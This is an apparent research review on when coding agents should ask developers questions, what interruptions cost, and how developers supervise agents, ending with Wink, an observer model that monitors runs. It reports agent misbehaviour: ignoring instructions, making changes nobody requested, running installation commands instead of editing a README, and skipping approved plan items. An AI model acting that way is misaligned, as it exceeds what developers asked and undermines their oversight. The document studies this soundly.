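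A plan can't supply a requirement that the agent never discovered. In the experiment with incomplete instructions, Liu, Liu and colleagues also had three models write a plan and then carry it out. The share of tasks on which the model met every requirement stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi K3, and fell from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote an incomplete plan and then followed it.

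More formal specifications may help a little. *CodeSpec* (2026) describes an agent that works from executable specifications. It resolved 28 of 200 feature requests at $0.16 per task, while Claude Code running the same model resolved 23 at $0.10 per task. But on a set of 100 tasks, the CodeSpec agent resolved 17 and a much simpler agent resolved 24. Evidence from everyday use is thin and, according to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), comes largely from companies that sell the tools. The paper's own interviews and analysis suggest that individual developers may benefit mainly because writing a specification makes them clarify what they want before handing over the work.

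In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers each review plans for two clearly specified features of a bookmark manager, one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and one in Waypoint, a tool for commenting on individual parts of a plan. Agents then carried out all 32 plans and also built the features 16 times without a plan. Every version passed every test of the requested behaviour. Reviewing and revising took an average of 8.2 minutes in the ordinary plan mode and 18.0 minutes in Waypoint, including the time the agent spent on revisions.

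The tests didn't measure everything the reviews achieved. Developers also used the reviews to add requirements that weren't in the original request, such as showing how many days remain before a deleted bookmark is permanently removed. The researchers checked the finished code for 51 such additions, design choices and requests for tests. The agents followed 31 of 33 from Waypoint plans but only 11 of 18 from ordinary ones, so agents don't always follow approved plans.

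When a request is complete, then, plan review mainly lets developers change or extend it. If the review takes 8.2 minutes of the developer's time and a wrong approach would waste 40, the review saves time only if it prevents such a mistake in more than about one task in five. In interviews for the same study, one developer recalled that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. If a mistake wastes 30 minutes, the review would have to prevent one in more than one task in four.

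## What interruptions cost developers

The earlier examples used an assumed total, *c*, of five minutes per question. This total combines the developer's time answering, the time and mistakes involved in getting back into other work, and the delay while the agent waits. One of these can rise while another falls.

Suppose an agent starts a one-hour task and stops at minute 5 to ask "CSV or Excel?" The developer is in a meeting until minute 60 and then takes one minute to answer, so the agent is idle for 56 minutes and finishes at minute 116 instead of minute 60. If the developer had been at their desk writing other code, they might have answered within a minute and the task would have finished almost on time, but they would have had to interrupt their own work.

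### Experiments on interrupted people

Most of the evidence on the effects of switching tasks predates coding agents. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most viewers agreed on, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while typing. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications, either without interruption or with one at a predicted best, predicted worst or random moment. The interruption was a full-screen window that asked them to choose a headline for a news story.

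Participants rated their annoyance 56% higher when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best, and their frustration 49% higher. (The paper's introduction calls the same 56% a reduction, which would be a much larger effect.) But the timing did not significantly affect how long the task took or how quickly people returned to it. The log recorded only whole seconds, so it could have missed short delays. The best moments were significantly better than random ones on only one measure, time pressure. In the video task, the interrupting window covered the clip that people were supposed to be watching, which an agent's question wouldn't normally do.

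*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) examined how interruptions affect speed and stress. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager and answered 12 emails in each of three conditions. In two of the conditions, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with questions either on the same topic as the emails or on something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

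| Average | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People worked about a tenth faster with interruptions and made no more mistakes. The times exclude the interruptions, so participants didn't necessarily finish sooner. The researchers suggest that people sped up and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this made them more stressed. The added stress appeared after only 20 minutes, and the experiment can't show whether it would grow or fade over a working day. Each email also took under two minutes, so participants had much less to keep in mind than a programmer halfway through a difficult bug.

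### How programmers get back into their code

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2009) used recordings of nearly 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers to measure edit lag, the time between a programmer's return from a break and their first edit. They counted a session as over after 15 minutes without activity.

Programmers made their first edit within a minute of resuming work in only 10% of the sessions that included editing, and took over half an hour in about 30%. The delay arose because they usually looked at other parts of the code first. In more detailed records of 1,213 sessions, they made a change without doing so in only 7.5%. Programmers who resumed work in the function they had last edited began editing within a minute 35% of the time, compared with 16% for those who visited other places first.

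Interruptions don't cause all of these delays. Programmers also read code before editing it when nothing has interrupted them, and the recordings don't show why anyone stopped, so a break could have been for lunch. A one-minute reply to an agent wouldn't count as a break, so the figures apply best to a developer who returns to a project after a long time with other agents or other work.

In a lab study by Parnin and DeLine (2010), *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, programmers who were given automatic summaries of their recent activity completed interrupted tasks at twice the rate of those who had only their own notes. An agent could attach a similar summary to its question, so that a developer who started the task two hours ago doesn't have to reconstruct it.

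### Where the 23 minutes come from

People often say it takes about 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption. The exact figure appears in an undated Gallup interview with Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, whose team followed 36 managers, analysts, developers and engineers for three days. The participants resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work the same day, after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average, and worked on about two other tasks in between. The figure therefore measures how long they stayed away from a task, including time spent on other useful work, not how long they needed to regain concentration.

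*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a published study from the same research, reports a slightly different average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds before people returned to interrupted work. The study observed 24 people at an outsourcing company. The standard deviation was 54 minutes and 48 seconds, more than twice the average, so a few very long absences probably pulled the average up and most people returned sooner. People interrupted themselves about half the time, for example to take a break. The 2008 email experiment contains no 23-minute figure for refocusing.

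Counting each question as 23 minutes of lost developer time would make the agent ask far too rarely. For the file-format mistake that wastes 40 minutes, the chance of error at which asking breaks even would rise from 13.9% to 64%, so the agent would go ahead even when its guess was probably wrong.

### How much of this applies to agents' questions

Participants in both experiments had to respond immediately. A coding agent's question usually stays on the screen until the developer looks at it, so the developer can finish a thought first. That should make switching easier, but the agent waits longer for an answer.

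What the developer is doing also matters. A developer watching the agent already has the task in mind, while one who has started three agents and gone back to their own code doesn't. Office workers in the 2005 study described interruptions about their current work as helpful and other interruptions as disruptive. The email experiment, however, found no significant difference in working time between the two kinds. Badly timed questions will likely annoy developers and constant ones will likely wear them out, but we can't derive a value for *c* in minutes from these experiments.

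Nobody appears to have published a figure for how many minutes a developer loses to each question from a coding agent. The available data cover pauses in general. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, recorded during the researchers' own daily work. The median wait for the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. Waiting for people took up 92.3% of session time, or 64.3% when each wait is capped at one hour.

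Most of these waits probably had nothing to do with a question. They include time spent reading the agent's work and time away from the computer. Still, they suggest how long a question might go unanswered. The agents completed a request in 4.3 minutes on average, so a 20-minute wait for an answer would take almost five times as long as the work.

Slow replies from developers also cost money. Model providers keep the conversation so far in a cache, and reading from it costs about a tenth as much as processing the text again. Zhu and colleagues found that the cache often expired before the developer replied.

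Developers wait for agents too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found from screen recordings of 44 tasks that developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI output. Many now fill such gaps by starting another agent. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran several coding sessions at once, most often three. One who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Others didn't notice when an agent had stalled or needed input, or lost track of which session was working on what. Running more agents can therefore leave them waiting longer for the developer.

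Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers plan parallel tasks, keeps a log of each session and shows which agents are waiting. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets (small, separate pieces of work) at a 63% higher rate and reported switching contexts less. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment tested all the parts together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from spotting unanswered questions sooner.

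Coding agents seem to take little account of these costs. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, checked the public documentation of five coding products, including GitHub's Copilot agent and Claude Code's scheduled routines. They found no evidence that any of the products estimates the cost of an interruption before contacting the developer.

### Asking early, together or without stopping

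A question disrupts developers least while they are still thinking about the task. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026) describes a system that asks questions while the developer is writing the request. If the developer writes that customers may check out as guests and later adds that every order must belong to an account, the system can point out the conflict before an agent starts work. The agent then doesn't sit idle waiting for an answer, and the developer doesn't have to return to an old task. But asking this early can't help with gaps that appear only once the agent has read the code.

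Bug reports offer some indirect support for asking early. *BRQGen* (2026) found that people who reported bugs in Home Assistant, a home-automation project, replied in about two hours when a maintainer asked for more information immediately, and in about six hours when the maintainer took four hours to ask. Late requests were also more likely to get no reply. Other differences between the reports could explain some of this, since maintainers may get to obscure bugs last.

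When an agent batches its questions, the developer has to switch tasks only once. If each answer takes a minute and getting back to other work takes four, three separate questions take 15 minutes and three asked together take seven. But the agent has to hold its first question until it has found the others, so batching makes most sense for questions that come up at about the same time, such as while the agent reads the project before editing.

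An agent can also ask a question and keep working while it waits for the answer. Suppose that in the hour-long export task, 40 of the remaining 55 minutes of work don't depend on the file format, and the developer still answers at minute 61.

| After asking at minute 5, the agent | Task finished at |
|---|---|
| Stops and waits | Minute 116 |
| Does the 40 minutes of unaffected work, then waits | Minute 76 |
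| Finishes with CSV and leaves the question open | Minute 60 if CSV is right, minute 76 if it has to redo 15 minutes of work |

With a 30% chance that CSV is wrong, the last option finishes at about minute 65 on average. A wrong guess wastes some computing, but the developer never has to review the wrong version. This works only if the agent can undo the work it based on the guess.

Moving to a different task while waiting is riskier. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), seven coding agents completed 11.5 percentage points fewer of the measured tasks when they switched between unfinished tasks within one session than in uninterrupted sessions, and costs rose. In OpenCode, one of the tools tested, adding a module that selected the relevant history and summarised the state of each task improved results by 5.5 to 15.5 points. A separate session for each task might avoid much of the problem, but the developer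 would have more sessions to track.

### Limiting the number of questions

A team could also limit how many questions the agent may ask per task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such limits in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, though on customer service rather than coding. Eight models handled requests about shopping, airlines, telecoms and retail orders from simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked.

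The researchers measured the burden on the user as well as the number of questions. A language model scored each question for how easy it was to read (*r*, from 0 to 20) and how much it was worth asking (*v*, from 0 to 10). A question was worth asking if the agent needed the answer, couldn't find it in the conversation or with its tools, and could expect the user to know it. The attention cost of one question is

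1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

so it ranges from 1 to 3, and a session's cost is the sum over its questions. A clear, useful question with *r* = 18 and *v* = 9 costs 1.2. A confusing one that the agent could have answered itself, with *r* = 10 and *v* = 2, costs 2.3.

Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and 75% of the time they judged the one with the higher attention cost to be more tiring. Pointless questions contributed much more to this than long ones did. But the annotators only read the conversations and had no other work to get back to. The units of attention cost also don't convert into minutes.

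With no limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session and earned 49.4 reward points out of 100.

| Question limit | Cut in attention cost | Reward points lost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the fairer measure because agents that asked nothing already earned about 35.5 points. By that measure, limiting agents to one question lost half of the points that questions can add. Just telling agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%.

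The best limit on questions depends on the model. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With one unit of attention valued at three reward points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

Whether limiting questions is worthwhile also depends on the task. In a separate test on research questions, the user had between two and 20 hidden clues and revealed one per question. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 15.6% and lowered the score by 3.1 points, which wasn't worthwhile at the same exchange rate between attention and points. A coding task with many unrelated gaps may be more like these research questions than like customer service.

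Zhang and colleagues also had the model check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, then approve, replace or block it. This reduced attention cost by a further 13%, with little loss of reward. The review removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike. Coding agents could use the same check to avoid repeating questions, such as which file format to use.

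A fixed limit applies regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do. An agent that uses its only question on the file format can't ask whether prices include tax, where a mistake could waste two days. Zhang and colleagues didn't count exchanges that the company's rules required, such as confirming a user's identity. A software team could similarly exempt the decisions it considers most serious.

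### Learning when a developer wants to be asked

An agent could learn from a developer's earlier responses instead of setting a limit. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a prototype they built to do this. They first surveyed 21 engineers. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig scores each action the agent proposes on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect and how often the developer has approved or rejected similar changes. Depending on the score, it allows the action silently, allows it but lists it for later review, or stops to ask the developer. Each decision the developer makes updates the scoring. Three rejections for a file that other programs rely on make Hedwig more cautious there, while five approvals for a minor helper file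 make it less cautious. Fixed rules, such as never editing production settings, always override the score.

The May 2026 paper tests Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 file changes in total. It uses invented decision histories, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real developers. It compares Hedwig with Claude Code, which has the same preferences written into its instructions. A language model judges which changes needed a stop.

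| Invented developer | Stops needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6 stops, including all 4 needed | 2 stops, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 stops | 0 stops |

Hedwig missed nothing for the cautious developer but interrupted the permissive one four times unnecessarily. The comparison covered only 11 changes, too few to show which system is better. Hedwig also learns mainly from whether developers approve or reject actions, which may not help it much in predicting when they want a clarifying question.

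Shukla and colleagues justify the extra stops by estimating that an unnecessary one takes two seconds of the developer's time. That estimate covers pressing a key to approve, but not the time the developer needs to get back into other work or the time the agent waits if the developer is away. Hedwig still lacks a controlled study with real developers, which would have to measure both.

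## Developers steering agents at work

Experiments with simulated users can't show how people steer an agent during a working day. Studies of real developers come closer, but in most of them the developers chose how closely to guide the agent, so it's hard to tell whether the guidance improved the result.

### Guiding each step or handing over the whole task

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use a coding agent on 33 open issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in projects they had worked on before. The agent was Cursor running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and sessions lasted about an hour. Most of the developers had never used a coding agent. They resolved 16 of 29 issues (55%), excluding four that they dropped for unrelated reasons.

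Some developers gave the agent the whole issue and asked for a solution, while others split the issue into smaller tasks and checked each result before moving on. The second approach worked far better, and so did two other kinds of involvement.

| What the developer did | Issues resolved when they did | Issues resolved when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Split the issue into steps | 83% | 38% |
| Gave the agent their own knowledge of the project | 64% (14 of 22) | 29% (2 of 7) |
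| Wrote some of the code by hand | 79% (11 of 14) | 33% (5 of 15) |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 53% (10 of 19) | 60% (6 of 10) |

The first row is consistent with 10 of 12 issues and 6 of 16, but the paper elsewhere reports 18 issues for the step-by-step group, so the exact split is unclear.

Working in steps took an average of 11.0 messages per issue, compared with 7.0 for handing over the whole issue. But it resolved more issues, so it took roughly 13 messages per resolved issue, compared with 18. Kumar and colleagues didn't compare times because they had told people to think aloud as they worked, which would have slowed them down.

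The developers chose their own approach, so these differences don't prove that splitting up an issue causes success. Someone who already has a good idea of the fix can divide it into steps, tell the agent what it needs to know and write part of the code, and would probably succeed more often anyway. The benefit could also be larger than it looks. One developer let the agent handle self-contained issues alone and guided it through those that touched many parts of the code. If others did the same, the step-by-step group had the harder issues. The groups also overlap, because some people first handed over the whole issue and switched to smaller steps when that attempt failed.

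Guidance may help because developers know things about the project that the agent doesn't. They drew on that knowledge in 49% of the messages that requested new code, but in 65% of those that requested a change to code the agent had just written. They seem to have noticed what the agent didn't know only after seeing what it did. Reviewing a small piece of work can bring out knowledge that a question at the start wouldn't, before much else depends on that work.

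An experiment with a different comparison appears to favour delegation. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes on a task with Copilot and 40 minutes on a similar task with OpenHands, in random order. Copilot at the time suggested code that the person then had to run, while OpenHands is an agent that edits files and runs commands itself. The tasks involved fixing bugs, adding features or analysing data from the web.

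| | Copilot | OpenHands agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| The person's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

With 20 people, the success rates amount to 5 and 12 correct solutions, so the average times rest on very few cases. The agent roughly halved the person's own time but didn't finish any sooner. The 12.5 minutes also leaves out any time people spent watching the agent work, and one participant complained of "just kind of sitting there". (In the Microsoft study, developers followed the agent live after 84% of their messages, although they could have done something else.)

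The study compared two tools and didn't test whether guiding an agent works better than leaving it alone. Much of the agent's advantage came from chores such as installing the right software versions, which took one person about eight minutes with Copilot. People also kept steering the agent by telling it what didn't work, asking what it had changed and sending it back to try again. Chen and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks that existing agents hadn't solved by themselves, so the 60% success rate is, if anything, evidence that a person's feedback helps.

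Delegating to the agent seemed to reduce students' understanding of the output, although the evidence for this is weaker. Of the students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Although they solved more tasks with the agent, they tended to disagree that they would use it in place of Copilot.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. It compares the same model with and without a person to work with on planning trips, writing the related-work section of a paper and analysing tables of data. Real users preferred the best collaborative agent's result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of trip plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. However, people may favour a result they helped to shape, and none of the tasks involved changing an existing software project.

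With simulated users, who can't have that bias, the results were mixed. GPT-4o's trip plans scored 0.64 out of 1 with a collaborator and 0.59 without, but it finished only 75% of them within the step limit, compared with 87% alone. On data analysis, the task most like programming, working with a simulated user lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.41 to 0.31 and its completion rate from 99% to 93%. GPT-4-turbo showed the same pattern. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real users, such as agents that didn't report what they were doing. These models are now very old, but the results show that adding a person doesn't automatically help, because the agent has to use the person's input well.

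### How Claude Code users change with experience

Outside experiments, developers mostly give agents short pieces of work. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), people working on production business software usually delegated only small, well-defined tasks. One said these take an agent from "a few dozen seconds to a minute". Usage data fit this description. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, found that the median turn, from the user's message until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns ran for more than about 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes a few months earlier.

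As Claude Code users gained experience, they gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Felder and colleagues, summarising earlier research, similarly report that experienced developers keep control through detailed instructions and selective oversight, while novices alternate between relying on the agent too much and avoiding it.

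But the figures don't establish that experienced users watch more carefully. People who turn off permission prompts can't stop an agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it, and some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. They aren't typical users either, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. The auto-approval figures also date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default, which it no longer does in many sessions.

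Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stops into groups, using 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user stopped the agent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
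| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords, keys or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 48% of its stops, the agent was trying to find out what the user wanted, either by offering a choice of approaches or by asking for clarification. Only 11% were for approval. Users also interrupted most often because of missing or mistaken information. At least 14% of their interruptions didn't correct anything, because the user already had what they needed or preferred to take over, so not every interruption should be counted as a failure of the agent.

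Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This suggests it can detect to some degree when it is likely to be wrong, but Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't show the questions were useful.

### Fewer interventions and more success inside Anthropic

Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions did not necessarily cause the improvement.

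A better agent would produce both changes without any such effect. If developers step in whenever the agent goes wrong, they will step in less with a model that makes fewer mistakes, and more tasks will succeed. Telling the same developers to ignore the old model's mistakes would also have reduced interventions, but success would probably have fallen. During those months, Anthropic released new models and improved the product around them, and employees had time to learn which tasks to give the agent and how to describe them.

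The success rate also covers only the most difficult category of task, while the number of interventions is an average over sessions in general. Claude judged both how difficult each task was and whether it succeeded, and it may have taken few complaints as a sign of success. Anthropic doesn't give the success rates, so "doubled" could mean from 20% to 40% or from 40% to 80%. To find out whether interrupting less improves results, the company would have to randomly assign similar tasks to developers who are allowed to interrupt and developers who aren't, using the same model.

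### How often developers push back

The SWE-chat dataset contains the messages developers typed to coding agents. Baumann and colleagues collected it from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed a tool that records their sessions. The first version, released in April 2026, covered 205 projects. By September the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 589 people and 707 projects, with more than 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The developers are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes the recording tool.

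For Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues counted three things:

- **Interruptions:** the user stopped the agent in the middle of its work in 4.5% of turns.
- **Pushback:** the user's next message objected to what the agent had done in 45.7% of turns.
- **Questions:** the agent stopped to ask the user something in about 3% of turns.

Pushback includes corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and reports that something doesn't work. In the export task from the first section, replying "Excel, please" to a finished CSV button would be a correction. It would still be one if the user had changed their mind about the format, so pushback isn't always a response to an agent's error. Nor does it mean that the session failed. A language model scored 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, though the dataset leaves out many failures because it doesn't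 capture sessions whose work the user abandoned entirely.

The 45.7% figure is approximate because a small language model labelled the messages. The model agreed with human judgments on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, while two people labelling independently agreed 94% of the time. Even so, developers clearly do most of their steering after the agent has finished a turn. They object at that point about ten times as often as they interrupt the agent while it is working.

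These results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude Code stops to ask more often than users stop it. Baumann and colleagues note the discrepancy but don't explain it. Part of the reason may be how they counted questions. Their example uses Claude Code's special tool for asking the user, and if they counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions written as ordinary text at the end of a reply. The kind of work also matters. Across all agents, 6.8% of turns included a question when the user wanted code written, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested.

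Agents could prevent only some of the pushback by asking more questions. Tang, Chen and colleagues traced about 12% of developers' objections to underspecified requests that the agent misread. If the same share applied here, a question might have helped in roughly 5% to 6% of turns, about twice the share in which Claude Code asked one. This estimate is rough because the two studies define objections differently.

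Developers also steer when the agent finishes planning. The tool call that presents a finished plan made up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of these interruptions may just be rejected plans, but either way the developers changed course before the agent had edited anything.

Other interruptions come later and are more frustrating. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a project's README, but it began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and resent the same request, word for word.

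### Is shared coding cheaper?

Baumann and colleagues also compared sessions by who wrote the code the developer kept. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of it, which they call "vibe coding". In 34%, the developer and the agent both contributed.

| Median per 100 lines kept | Agent wrote nearly everything | Person and agent both wrote code |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the agent | $2.71 | $0.92 |
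| Time in the session | 10.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

The researchers suggest that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive, but these measures favour shared work. They divide the agent's cost by all the lines kept, including those the developer wrote. An agent that spends $2 writing 100 lines costs $2 per 100 lines. If it spends $1 writing 50 and the developer writes the other 50, the measured cost falls to $1 per 100 lines, although the agent is no more efficient. The session time also leaves out coding that the developer did before or after the session.

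People pushed back about as much when they let the agent write all the code (vibe coding) as when they shared the writing with it. They kept a larger share of the agent's code when vibe coding, 65% compared with 56%, which could mean that the code was better or that they checked it less. A security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded changes and 0.15 in shared ones, which gives some support to the second explanation. However, people may use the two approaches for different kinds of project, and a third of all the warnings came from one rule about how automated build scripts refer to outside code.

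### Why developers step in and where they want to be asked

Session records don't show what developers would have preferred. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed people who use coding agents and reported the results in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after discarding those that were incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise suspect. Most of the 203 respondents lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code.

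More than half (57%) said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their reasons mostly concerned the task, not dangerous actions:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had requested | 51% |
| It was about to change files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
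| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

Wu and colleagues asked respondents when an agent should stop and check with them, and 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, while 57% chose ambiguous instructions. In terms of the rule *pqL* > *c*, a mistake in production code can cause a large loss, and ambiguous instructions create a high chance of a wrong guess.

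Developers tended to want check-ins for problems they had already had. Of those who had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to ask about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Of those who had stepped in because it used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. There was no such link for risky commands, perhaps because developers want protection from rare disasters even if they have never had to prevent one.

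Respondents also rated how much independence they give an agent in 11 kinds of work. They were most willing to let it work independently on testing and documentation, and least willing on planning and security. But consistent differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%, so a default that suits one developer may annoy another. The rest of the variation may partly reflect developers treating particular tasks in their own way. The 21 engineers whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed found it frustrating to set the right level of autonomy, and their preferences changed over time.

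### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check what the agent does while writing it. Wu and colleagues asked people how often they approve seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands, reading secret files or connecting to outside services, without looking closely. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% did, which was not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else.

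Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. People who work more intensively with agents may both hear of more incidents and get used to approving requests, so the difference doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

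Approving something at a glance can also be sensible, for example when a developer has seen the same harmless command many times. The survey didn't record whether anyone approved an action that caused damage. Anthropic's tests are better evidence that people miss dangers when they approve quickly, because people in those tests let through many more dangerous commands than an automated reviewer did.

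Supervision is hard work even when agents save effort overall. Of the respondents, 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half said both. The most demanding activities were understanding code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was right (57%). All of these remain when the agent stops asking for permission, so removing prompts would only partly reduce the work of supervision.

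The effort can also affect the quality of the checking. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was somewhat more common among people who found it demanding to handle approval requests and other interruptions, or to monitor agents while doing other work. The correlations are weak (about 0.2), and a one-time survey can't show which came first. But the correlations are consistent with the laboratory finding that interruptions make people feel more stressed and pressed for time.

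When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned more reliable work, 35% mentioned seeing what the agent does and why, 34% mentioned limits on what it can do, and 19% mentioned ways to undo its mistakes. More reliable work depends mainly on a better model, but product makers or teams could add the other three features now.

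### Correcting the agent without calling the developer

If developers mostly step in because an agent has strayed from its instructions, another model could make some of those corrections. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this in *Wink*. It runs at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent. They found misbehaviour in 29% of a sample of about 43,000 runs. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, repeatedly misused its tools in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in 7% and got stuck in a loop in 5%. Some runs had more than one problem.

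Wink works alongside the agent in four steps:

1. At regular intervals (every five steps in one experiment), it sends the record of the run so far to a second model, the observer.
2. The observer checks the record for the known kinds of misbehaviour while the agent carries on working.
3. If it finds one, it writes a short correction, such as a reminder of the original task or the right way to call a tool.
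4. The system adds the correction to the agent's conversation, where the agent reads it before its next step. The developer doesn't see it.

In one case, a developer told the agent to use a particular code-review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started reading the code itself. The observer told it to use the tool as instructed. The agent then used it and finished the review.

Agents recovered 91% of the time when Wink intervened once in a run and 79% when it intervened more than once. Recovery meant that another model saw progress and no repeat of the problem in the next 15 steps. These rates had no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues observed that agents sometimes corrected themselves before the guidance arrived. In a fairer test, they had the observer check some runs without sending corrections. It found misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks in those runs and 15.1% in runs with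 corrections, a much smaller effect than the 91% recovery rate suggests.

The best evidence comes from a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half, with Wink switched on for one group only.

| Measure | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% |
| Text processed by the model per session | −5.3% |
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) |
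| Agent's working time per session | −4.3% (not statistically significant) |

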